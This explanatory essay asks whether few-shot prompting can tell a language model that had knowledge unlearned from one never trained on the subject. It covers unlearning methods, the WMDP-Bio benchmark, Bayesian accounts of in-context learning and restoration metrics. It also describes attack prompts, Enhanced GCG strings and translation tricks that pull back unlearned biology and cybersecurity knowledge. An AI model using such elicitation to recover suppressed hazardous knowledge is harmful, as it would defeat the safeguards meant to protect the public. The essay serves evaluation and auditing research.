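# Few-shot restoration of unlearned knowledge as a test of whether a language model ever learned a subject

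## Suppressed knowledge, absent knowledge and the idea of the test

A large language model learns about a subject from text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of documents. Developers sometimes want a model to lack particular knowledge, for privacy or copyright reasons, or because they worry that a model with enough virology in it could help someone build a weapon. They can remove the unwanted text before training, or they can train on everything and then train the model further until the unwanted knowledge stops appearing in its answers. Few-shot restoration is a proposed way to tell from outside which method a developer used. The tester puts a few worked examples in the prompt and sees how quickly the right answers return.

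### Two models with the same score

Suppose the target subject, the knowledge that somebody wants gone, is bread baking, and two models take a quiz of a hundred baking questions with four options each. Model A's developer removed the recipes, the baking forums and the chapters on yeast and gluten from its training text, so it guesses more or less at random and gets about 25 right. Model B was trained on all of that text, and its original version scored 90. Its developer then trained it further to make it bad at baking, and now it also gets about 25.

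The quiz can't distinguish model A from model B because it records only the letter each one outputs. To output the right letter, a model must have the fact somewhere in its weights, and the question must lead to it. In model A the fact is missing. In model B the fact may well be intact but no longer reachable by ordinary questions, which is called suppression. Or the extra training may have destroyed it. A score of 25 is equally consistent with all three possibilities.

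Something similar happens with real models. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) tried several methods of removing biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, an openly available model that originally answered 69% of a set of biology questions correctly. Two of the resulting models had nearly the same score, 24.98% and 26.08%. The researchers then added attack prompts, text designed to force out the old answers, before the questions and recorded each model's highest score, which was 28% for one model and 60% for the other.

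Diamant and colleagues conclude that if any method recovers the information, the model had suppressed it rather than forgotten it. That inference is reasonable, but a failure to recover the information doesn't show that the model forgot it. A model that stays at 28% may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have knowledge that an untried attack would recover.

### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

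Unlearning is further training that aims to remove the effect of some of a model's earlier training. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition, which splits the model's training data into a forget set and a retain set. The goal is to adjust the model until it behaves like one trained only on the retain set.

Training a new model from scratch on the retain set would do this by construction, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, treat such retraining as the gold standard. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) estimates that it would cost millions of dollars in many cases, and Diamant and colleagues mention hundreds of millions for a single run of a large model. Researchers therefore look for cheaper approximations, and from here on "unlearned model" means a model produced by one of them.

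The definition concerns behaviour, so a model could satisfy it on every question anyone thought to ask and still carry the forget set in its weights. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) set an even weaker goal in *Large Language Model Unlearning*. They want the model's output to differ as much as possible from the unwanted text, and they accept strings of blank space as a success.

The other route is pretraining data filtering, which removes documents on the target subject before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their data using a list of forbidden keywords and, for part of it, a classifier that judged the flagged documents. No filter catches everything, so a "never-trained" model has usually seen a little of the subject. Still, it is a good enough stand-in for the retrained model, which unlearning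 is meant to approximate. One can therefore think of the restoration test as checking whether the unlearned model still resembles a never-trained one when the prompt contains examples.

The unlearning methods mostly share one form. They minimise a sum,

forget loss + λ × retain loss,

in which the forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the target subject, the retain loss falls as it stays good at everything else, and λ sets the balance. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

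- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights so that the forget text becomes less and less probable. LLMU, the version from Yao and colleagues, adds training on random mismatched answers and a term that keeps the model close to the original on normal prompts.
- NPO, or negative preference optimisation, comes from Zhang and colleagues and treats the forget text as a set of rejected answers. Its push weakens as those answers become less probable than they were in the original model, whereas plain gradient ascent keeps pushing until the model produces gibberish.
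- SimNPO, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the original model. They argue that the comparison makes NPO waste effort on passages the original had barely memorised.
- RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. It drives the activations for target-subject text toward a fixed random direction and holds the others in place.
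- Circuit breaking, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also works on activations. It trains the model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, which interrupts the harmful answer partway.
- ELM, or erasure of language memory, uses the model as its own judge. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, train it to favour the words it would expect from a novice in the subject over the words it would expect from an expert.

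None of these objectives includes a term for whether a fact remains in the weights. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and ELM act on output word probabilities, while RMU and circuit breaking act on internal activations. A fact might disappear as a side effect, but training stops when the outputs or activations look right. This is the main reason to suspect suppression.

### WMDP-Bio

Much of the evidence comes from one set of multiple-choice questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Specialists wrote the questions, which cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, includes topics such as viral genetics, viral vectors and the history of biological weapons. It has about 1,270 questions, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026).

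The questions test hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public quiz on how to build a weapon would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that comes before the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and they removed any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed questions private and used them to check the proxy. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

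Every question has four options, so the chance level is 25%. In the standard scoring, the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Even a model that would write only blank space or nonsense therefore gets a score. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on WMDP-Bio and Yi-34B scored 76.3%. After Li and colleagues applied their method, CUT, which like RMU works on activations, the models scored 29.3% and 30.9%, respectively.

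A model that knows no biology can still score above 25% on WMDP-Bio by exploiting patterns in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right.

Li and colleagues write that models with low scores likely lack the knowledge they would need to help with malicious use. That inference seems reasonable for a model never trained on the subject, but whether an unlearned model lacks the knowledge is the question in dispute. Li and colleagues were aware of this problem. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers off the activations of their unlearned models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is some evidence that the knowledge is gone, but running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most people who deal with a commercial model never get.

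### Few-shot prompts and the hypothesis

Few-shot prompting means placing solved examples in the prompt before the question the model is meant to answer. The terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt contains one example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The examples don't change the model's weights, so any improvement they produce is lost when the next prompt omits them.

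For the bread quiz, a three-shot prompt might look like this:

```
Which ingredient makes dough rise?
A salt   B yeast   C oil   D sugar   ->  B

What does kneading develop in dough?
A gluten   B starch   C bran   D fat   ->  A

Why do bakers slash the top of a loaf?
A to cool it   B to salt it   C to let it expand   D to dry it   ->  C

What gives a pretzel its dark, shiny crust?
A honey   B vinegar   C an alkaline bath   D rice flour   ->
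```

Only the last question is scored, and none of the examples contains its answer, the alkaline bath. A model that answers correctly must have got the answer from somewhere other than the examples, or guessed.

The evaluator then gives this prompt to both models from the bread quiz. The hypothesis is that a few examples should quickly bring back suppressed knowledge but do little for a model that never learned the subject. With invented numbers, model B's score might rise from 25 to 70 after four examples, while model A's rises from 25 to 28 and stays there. This rise is called restoration, and the evaluator measures how large it is and how few examples it takes.

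The expectation has some theoretical support. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that a model infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt, then answers in line with it. On that account, three baking questions indicate that the concept is baking, which should help a model use any baking knowledge still in its weights. Model A has no such knowledge to use. But Xie and colleagues tested their account on a small artificial dataset, with no unlearning involved, and they also observed cases in which a model did worse with examples than with none. The theory therefore makes the hypothesis plausible but does little more to support it.

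O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning (additional training on a smaller dataset) tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities without changing the capabilities themselves, so a little more fine-tuning revives them. The restoration test applies the same logic but uses a prompt instead of extra training. This is a significant change because fine-tuning can alter the wrapper, while a prompt has to draw out the knowledge with the wrapper still intact.

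Diamant and colleagues have already built this idea into a benchmark. They put question-and-answer pairs before WMDP questions to "nudge" an unlearned model toward its original knowledge. The pairs come first from general biology, then from safe questions close to the removed subject, and finally from the removed subject itself. The last case also simulates a user who already knows some of the hazardous material and wants more from the model.

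### Who would want the test

Suppose an evaluator, say at a government institute or an auditing firm, can send prompts to a commercial model and read its responses. The developer announces that it filtered dual-use biology out of the training data, and the model scores 27% on the WMDP-Bio questions. Filtering would produce this score, but so would unlearning, at a small fraction of the cost.

An evaluator has good reason to care whether a model unlearned a subject or never learned it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models pretrained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering therefore offers much more assurance than unlearning if the weights leak or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

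An evaluator can't simply look up what a developer filtered from a model's training data. By the time O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025, several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. An evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the model and measure how quickly the knowledge returns, or run probes. One with only query access has prompts, the model's text output and perhaps the probabilities of the answer letters. Few-shot prompting is appealing mainly because it works within those limits and takes almost no effort or compute.

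To get from a quick recovery to "this model once learned the subject", and from a flat one to "this model never did", the evaluator needs five premises:

1. The knowledge survives unlearning and remains in the weights.
2. Examples in the prompt reactivate it.
3. The same examples do little for a model that never learned the subject.
4. An outsider who can only send queries can see the difference.
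5. Nobody trained the model to hide it.

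## Four ways in which examples in a prompt can raise a score

Adding a few solved questions to a prompt can raise a model's score in four ways. The examples can get the model to answer at all, help it recall knowledge it already has, teach it something new, or show it how to guess well. Only recall counts as restoring what the model once learned, and an evaluator running the restoration test can't tell from the score alone which of the four caused a rise.

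### Answering, recall, teaching and guessing

Suppose model B from the bread quiz responds to the pretzel question with a paragraph about Bavaria, or with nothing. A scoring program that looks for a letter will mark the question wrong. If model B gives a letter on only 40 of the 100 questions and picks at random, it scores about 10. Four examples that each end in a single letter might get it to give a letter on all 100, and random picking would then score about 25. This 15-point gain requires no knowledge of baking, and four geography examples could have produced it too.

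Ordinary models also fail to answer sometimes. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Without examples, 12.2% of its outputs contained no recognisable label. The reported accuracy of 92.4% excludes those outputs, and counting them as wrong would lower it to about 81%. The gain from getting a model to answer should be larger in unlearned models, since some unlearning methods treat blank output as a success, and smaller in never-trained models that still write normally. It mostly disappears when the evaluator compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, as in the standard WMDP-Bio scoring.

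The test is meant to detect recall. If the example questions about yeast, gluten and slashed loaves make model B better at questions like the pretzel one, and the gain doesn't come from answering more often or guessing better, the facts probably came from its weights. If the knowledge survived unlearning, recall should move an unlearned model's score back toward the original model's. It should not help a model that was never trained on the subject, except with material the filter missed.

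Examples can also teach the model facts that help it answer the scored questions. Suppose an example asks what bakers dip pretzels in before baking and gives the answer as lye, a strongly alkaline solution. This partly answers the question about the crust. Models A and B can use the fact equally well, so teaching should raise both scores, although some unlearned models use supplied facts worse than never-trained ones do. An evaluator can reduce the effect by choosing examples that don't help answer the scored questions, but this is difficult in a narrow subject, where one fact often implies another.

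Finally, examples can show a model how to guess. Quiz writers tend to make the correct option longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. If the longest option is correct in all four examples, a model might choose the longest option in the fifth question, whether or not it has read about bread. Both models should gain about equally from this. It could raise scores a lot on WMDP-Bio, where always choosing the longest option does far better than chance.

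There is little evidence that examples teach models how to guess. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in their examples with random English words. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the answer directly, even in multiple-choice tasks, where each question has its own options. The researchers suggest that correct answers in such tasks tend to be of a certain kind (in one science quiz, objects like bolts and screws) and that models exploit this. Their experiments didn't examine option length.

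Comparing an unlearned model with a never-trained one removes much of the gain from teaching and guessing, because both models get it, but doesn't remove the answering effect. If unlearning has made a model less likely to answer, examples can raise its score while the never-trained model's score doesn't change, which is the same pattern that recall produces.

### Recall as inference about the subject

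The leading theory of recall is the one by Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers the concept behind the examples in its prompt. A concept here is a kind of text, and the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

The first factor is how likely the answer would be if the concept were known, and the second is how probable that concept is given the prompt. The second factor follows from Bayes' rule. Training gives each concept a prior weight, and the examples raise or lower that weight according to how well the concept predicts them. The examples don't change what the model would answer under a given concept.

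Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents from five hidden concepts, each a set of rules for which symbol tends to follow which. They proved that a model that has learned such data perfectly will identify the right concept as the number of examples grows, provided each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples take away. Longer examples therefore help, and the accuracy of their trained models rose with both the number and the length of the examples.

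They also built prompts from five concepts that were absent from the training data, and in-context learning, the general name for improvement from examples in a prompt, failed. The closest the theory comes to a prediction about models never trained on a subject is that examples can't select a concept that was absent from training. But the concepts in this experiment were rules for ordering symbols, which are much simpler than a subject like virology, and a real model never trained on virology would still have learned plenty of related material that it might draw on.

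On this account, suppression changes the prior weights. The unlearned model still has a "baking expert" concept and would answer well under it, but further training has made that concept so unlikely that the model doesn't use it for an ordinary question.

### Why wrong answers in the examples can still help

If examples work mainly by identifying the subject, it shouldn't matter much whether their answers are right. Min and colleagues tested this on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct answers with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks.

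Performance fell more, by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups, when Min and colleagues replaced the example questions with random sentences from an unrelated collection. So the subject of the examples generally mattered more than whether their answers were correct. By the same logic, a bread prompt with scrambled answers would still show that the subject is baking, and could still bring back some of model B's knowledge.

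GPT-3 was the largest model in that study, and newer results are more mixed. Krishna Kumar found that eight correct examples raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5% to 79.3% across eight classification tasks, while eight examples with systematically wrong labels lowered it to 52.8%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reports large drops in performance for two small models, Zamba2-1.2B and Mamba2-1.3B, when every example was wrong.

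The kind of error probably explains part of the difference. Random labels are sometimes right and follow no rule. Krishna Kumar swapped the labels consistently, such as by calling every positive review negative, so the examples demonstrated a rule that contradicted the meaning of the words. An evaluator who wants wrong-answer examples as a control should therefore prefer random answers to consistently reversed ones, but should still expect some models to perform worse with them.

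In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that ordinary few-shot tests mix together. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task and applying what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels from the examples. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, and learning by removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols, so that "positive" might become 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next. With these symbols, a model could do well only by working out the pairing from the examples.

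The two abilities scaled differently across 16 classification datasets. Recognition appeared even in the smallest GPT-3 model, which scored about 10 points above random guessing with eight randomly labelled examples. Recognition improved little with larger models or more examples, whereas learning was weak in small models and improved with both. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary symbols as with the normal labels.

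This offers a rough guide to reading a restoration curve. A gain that arrives within the first few examples and then levels off looks more like recall or adjustment to the answer format, while one that keeps growing through the thirtieth example looks more like teaching. The guide is rough because Pan and colleagues studied new labels, not new facts, and left out multiple-choice datasets. They also acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches an unfamiliar pattern to something from its training.

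*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) presented evidence that the two abilities depend on different attention heads, components that control which earlier words influence a prediction. The recognition heads gave more weight to the labels in the examples, and the learning heads gave more to the question being scored. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining. If so, two models from separate training runs might respond differently to the same examples for reasons unrelated to the target subject, which complicates any comparison between an unlearned model and one never trained on that subject.

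### An invented case with numbers

The following calculation uses invented numbers to show what recall would look like if the Bayesian account were exactly right. Suppose unlearning has left model B with a weight of 1% on "answer as a baking expert" and 99% on "answer as someone who knows nothing about baking". It would get 70% of the questions right as an expert and 25% otherwise. Each baking example multiplies the odds that it answers as an expert by 3.

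The odds start at 1 to 99. After n examples they are 3ⁿ to 99, so

expert weight = 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 99),

accuracy = 25% + 45% × expert weight.

Model A has no expert component for the examples to favour, so its accuracy stays at 25%.

| Examples | Expert weight | Unlearned model B | Never-trained model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8% | 29% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 57% | 25% |
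| 8 | 98.5% | 69% | 25% |

The curve is S-shaped, with most of the recovery coming between the third example and the sixth. An evaluator who stopped at two examples would see a gain of about 4 points and might well put it down to noise, although model B still has all its baking knowledge.

The speed of recovery depends on how deeply the knowledge is suppressed and how informative the examples are. The plateau better indicates how much knowledge is left. If unlearning had pushed the expert weight down to 0.01%, model B would need about four more examples to reach the same point, but it would still climb to 70%. If unlearning had instead destroyed half of the expert's advantage over guessing, the curve would rise just as early but level off at about 47%.

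### Bayesian curves in trained models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted curves of this general kind to trained models. Their formula includes a prior weight for each task, the probability of an example under each task, and a factor for how much evidence one example provides. In the bread calculation, the multiplier of 3 combines the last two.

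They used the formula to ask whether further training removes knowledge or only lowers its prior weight. Following Xie and colleagues, they trained small models on artificial data with five concepts, then fine-tuned them on one concept, which made the other four less likely to appear. They then used examples to bring those four back. Modest fine-tuning changed the prior weights a great deal but the knowledge of each concept much less. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before examples stopped bringing back the other four concepts.

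Arora and colleagues also compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They concluded that instruction tuning had made unwanted behaviours less likely at the start, but that examples could still bring them back. This is suppression in the sense used in the restoration test, but it concerns behaviour, which a model can adopt without recalling any particular fact.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) report a newer test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would make various statements, such as that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a persona the model doesn't normally adopt. As the number of these answers grew, the probability that the model's own answer fitted the persona changed little at first, then rose rapidly,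 then levelled off.

In the same experiments, they added a vector to the language model's activations to push it toward or away from the persona. In their fitted model, this changes the prior weight, so it should shift the curve without altering its basic shape. This held except when the push was very strong. Pushing away from the persona increased the number of examples needed, and the fitted model predicted the crossover point, where the persona becomes the more likely source of the answer, with a correlation of 0.97. The exception for very strong pushes is relevant to methods like RMU, which may push activations well outside their usual range.

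Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, so the constant multiplier in the bread calculation overstates their effect. They replace the number of examples, n, with n raised to a power below 1. With an invented power of 0.7, the expert weight after five examples would be 23%, not 71%, and accuracy would be about 35%. Model B would need eight examples for the expert weight to exceed one half. An evaluator who expected a faster rise could wrongly conclude that the model had nothing to recover.

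None of this establishes that language models perform Bayesian inference. The strongest evidence that they do comes from controlled settings. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a small model with the transformer architecture that most language models use, and its predictions closely matched the Bayesian ones. The remaining gap between the model and an ideal predictor nearly vanished after three or four examples. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof by Xie and colleagues doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

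There is also evidence against the account. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, the property means that a learner's predictions shouldn't drift on average when it treats its own guesses as new data. Arora and colleagues found that, on seven released models, their Bayesian formula generally fitted about as well as curves with no Bayesian basis, and they don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian learners. The account is useful for working out what the restoration test should show under pure suppression, but an actual unlearned model may not follow the curve.

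### Where the calculation breaks down

The bread calculation assumes that unlearning changes the prior weight but not the expert's knowledge. Arora and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when they repeated their artificial-data experiment with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one set of outputs over another. DPO lowered the probabilities the models assigned to correct symbols within every concept, including the one it was supposed to favour, and the fitted curves became less accurate as training went on. NPO is an adaptation of DPO that keeps only the rejected outputs, so it might do similar damage.

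Partial damage would lower the plateau. Complete damage would reduce the expert's accuracy to 25% and make model B's curve as flat as model A's. An evaluator could then correctly conclude from the flat curve that the knowledge is gone, but would be wrong to conclude that model B had never learned to bake.

The calculation also doesn't match standard WMDP scoring. It assumes that model B sometimes answers as an expert and sometimes guesses, whereas the standard method takes the letter with the highest probability. Suppose the expert puts all its probability on one letter and the guesser spreads its probability evenly over four. Even with a 1% expert weight, the expert's letter gets 25.75% and each of the others 24.75%, so the expert's letter is always chosen and the model scores 70% without any examples. An unlearned model that scores near chance under this rule therefore can't be this kind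 of mixture. Unlearning must have shifted probability toward particular wrong letters, damaged the knowledge, or disrupted the model's processing of the question.

The calculation also assumes that baking examples always make the expert more likely. For an unlearned model they might make it less likely, because further training has taught the model to behave differently when the target subject comes up. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a backdoor, a hidden cue that switches on some behaviour. In this account, unlearning links words from the forget set to disrupted activations, so those words cause the disruption wherever they appear.

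They tested this on models that had unlearned biology and cybersecurity material. In general-knowledge questions, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forget set. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the correct option was still there and the change shouldn't have made the questions harder. The average reduction rate was 23.3 for RMU and two related methods, and 43.3 for a group of preference-based methods that included NPO and SimNPO.

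Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. The accuracy drop shows that vocabulary from the target subject can make an unlearned model perform worse, but it doesn't show that the knowledge survived, because a word could disrupt the model's answers either way. Few-shot examples from the target subject contain a lot of this vocabulary. The scored question may already contain enough of it to disrupt the model, in which case the examples would add little harm. But if each example cut the expert's odds to a third instead of tripling them, five examples would take the expert weight from 1% to about 0.004%. Model B would then stay at 25%, like model A, even though model B's baking knowledge is intact.

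## How restoration and its speed are measured

The bread calculation started from an expert weight, which an evaluator can't look up in a real model. The evaluator can only give the same prompts, with and without examples, to the unlearned model, the original model and, if one exists, a model never trained on the subject, and then compare their scores.

### Restored share, speed and contrast

Write A(k) for a model's accuracy when the prompt contains k examples, and add a letter for the model: u for unlearned, o for original, n for never-trained. The restored share is

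R(k) = [A_u(k) − A_u(0)] / [A_o(k) − A_u(0)].

R is the amount the examples raised the unlearned model's score, divided by the amount they would have had to raise it to match the original model's score. It is therefore 0 when the examples have no effect and 1 when the two models score the same. The original model gets the same k examples because examples help most models a little, whatever they know.

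Restoration speed is the smallest k at which R(k) reaches one half, so a lower number means faster recovery. If R(k) never reaches one half, the speed is undefined. The one-half threshold is a convention, and a stricter evaluator could require three quarters.

The hypothesis also makes a claim about never-trained models, so the test needs a contrast:

C(k) = [A_u(k) − A_u(0)] − [A_n(k) − A_n(0)].

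This is the unlearned model's gain minus the never-trained model's gain. Here are invented scores for three models on a baking quiz.

| Examples | Original | Unlearned | Never-trained | Restored share | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 26% | 27% | 0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | 29% | 14% | 4 points |
| 4 | 70% | 44% | 31% | 41% | 14 points |
| 8 | 71% | 56% | 33% | 67% | 24 points |
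| 16 | 71% | 60% | 34% | 76% | 27 points |

With eight examples, the unlearned model has gained 30 of a possible 45 points, or 67%. The never-trained model has gained 6, so the contrast is 24 points. The restoration speed is 8, although the unlearned model must have regained half of the 45 points somewhere between four and eight examples.

Researchers measured how quickly retraining restores unlearned knowledge before anyone measured this with prompts. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes relearn time, the number of passes through the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this number has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 50 training steps, nobody can tell whether that is fast enough to mean the knowledge was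 hidden. The survey also describes the Anamnesis Index, which compares the relearn time with that of a model that never saw the data. A value near 1 means that the two models learn the data at about the same speed. Comparing an unlearned model with one that never learned the subject provides the same kind of baseline for few-shot prompts.

Deeb and Roger use a simpler ratio. They retrain an unlearned model on some of the removed facts, test it on others, and divide its accuracy by that of the original model after the same retraining. They report that at least 88% of the accuracy comes back. But this ratio counts correct guesses as restored knowledge. If the original model scores 70% and the unlearned model still scores 25% by guessing, the ratio is already 36%. Subtracting the 25% starting score from both accuracies corrects for this, and in this example a ratio of 88% becomes a restored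 share of about 81%.

The restored share, R, is only informative when the original model does well on the questions and the unlearned model starts well below it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct unlearn well-known algorithms and then gave them hints. With detailed hints, the unlearned version recovered one algorithm, the inverse of a text-compression step, at a rate of 37.5%, against 0.8% for the original. R would be far above 1 in this case. A model can't recover more than it lost, so the extra training probably changed something else, such as how the model uses hints. On another algorithm the original scored 0.0%, so R has no sensible denominator.

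The contrast is harder to obtain because it needs a model that was never trained on the subject. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids the expense of training one by using a subject that no model could know. All ten of the models it tested scored 0% on questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The paper's measure uses activations, but an evaluator with only query access could write a quiz on an invented subject and see how much k examples raise the score when there is nothing to recall. This is a rough substitute, since the invented quiz may be easier or harder to guess than the real one.

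### Percentage increases from a low start

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that simple prompting raised accuracy on unlearned subjects by up to 1750%. The largest increase came from translating the questions into Farsi, not from few-shot examples, in a test of a version of Llama-3-8B that had unlearned cybersecurity. Its accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

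The starting score was so low because Doshi and Stickland count an unanswered question as wrong, and the unlearned model rarely answered. Dividing by a number that close to zero makes even a small change look large. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% would be an increase of 100%.

This still partly affects the restored share. The original Llama scored 46.6% on the same questions in English, so R is (17.8 − 1.0) / (46.6 − 1.0), or 37%, for a model that still scores below chance. An evaluator could count only the accuracy above 25%, which would reduce R to zero, but that overcorrects if the model answers a fifth of the questions and gets them all right. Scoring by letter probabilities is better, as is reporting the answer rate and the accuracy on answered questions separately.

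### Control examples

These formulas measure how much a score rises. To find out why it rises, the evaluator can replace the examples with ones that lack one feature and see how much of the gain remains. The table shows which of the four effects each kind of example can produce.

| Examples in the prompt | Answering | Recall | Teaching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another subject | yes | no | no | some |
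| A nearby harmless subject | yes | some | little | some |
| Target subject, random answers | yes | yes | little | little |
| Target subject, held-out, right answers | yes | yes | little | yes |
| Target subject, overlapping with the scored questions | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The gain from geography examples comes mostly from the answering effect, plus any general techniques for multiple-choice questions that the examples demonstrate. Doshi and Stickland used examples like these. Before each scored question, they placed five solved questions from one subject of MMLU, a general-knowledge quiz with 57 subjects.

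The examples can also come from a nearby harmless subject. Questions about brewing mention yeast and fermentation, so they might help an unlearned model recall baking while revealing few facts about bread. If they help more than the geography examples do, the extra gain is a sign of recall. Brewing examples may work better than baking examples if words from the target subject disrupt the unlearned model in the way Dang and colleagues describe.

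Randomizing the answers removes the correct facts and any link between an option's length and its correctness, so the remaining gain should come from answering and recall.

Held-out examples are questions from the target subject that the evaluator never scores. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 of them in their few-shot prompts. These examples can still teach the model if their facts help it answer the scored questions.

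Suppose the unlearned model in the first table scores 26% without examples, 29% after eight geography examples, 48% after eight baking examples with random answers, and 56% after eight baking examples with correct answers. The first 3 points are probably the answering effect. The next 19 depend on the subject but not on correct answers, which fits recall. The last 8 could come from teaching, guessing, or recall that the wrong answers had prevented. The never-trained model gained 6 points from the same eight correct examples, so teaching and guessing could account for most of those 8 points.

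The evaluator should also run every prompt on the original model. That model answers nearly every question even without examples, so the answering effect can't explain its rise from 66% to 71%. If its score drops when examples are added, the examples are confusing or badly formatted, and a flat curve from the unlearned model is not evidence of what the unlearned model knows.

### Tests that teach what they should detect

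When a model's score rises during a restoration test, the tester may have supplied the knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the standard tests of unlearning in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning and from prompts optimised by a program.

For fine-tuning, they turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, can't have known any of them. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Since the authors have nothing to do with one another, the training shouldn't have helped, but accuracy rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that a model can learn and exploit. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have called it recovered knowledge.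 (It also means that an invented subject is a poor stand-in for ignorance unless the evaluator checks the quiz for such patterns.)

For prompts, Feng and colleagues looked at Enhanced GCG, an attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens, or word pieces, that makes an unlearned model give the old answers. Earlier researchers had used it to reach nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about

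1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

Each token comes from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, so the string can hold up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

In principle, the string has room for all the answers the model got right.

The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to the answers to the others. Although a string has room for those answers, the search could more plausibly have found one that improves guessing than one that contains them.

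In a more convincing experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test until it had overfitted, then optimised a string on that copy using seven questions. Putting the string before the test questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had never been made to unlearn anything. The string may have carried information over from the copy, as they argue, or it may have helped the model use what it already knew. Either way, a 14-point rise doesn't require suppressed knowledge.

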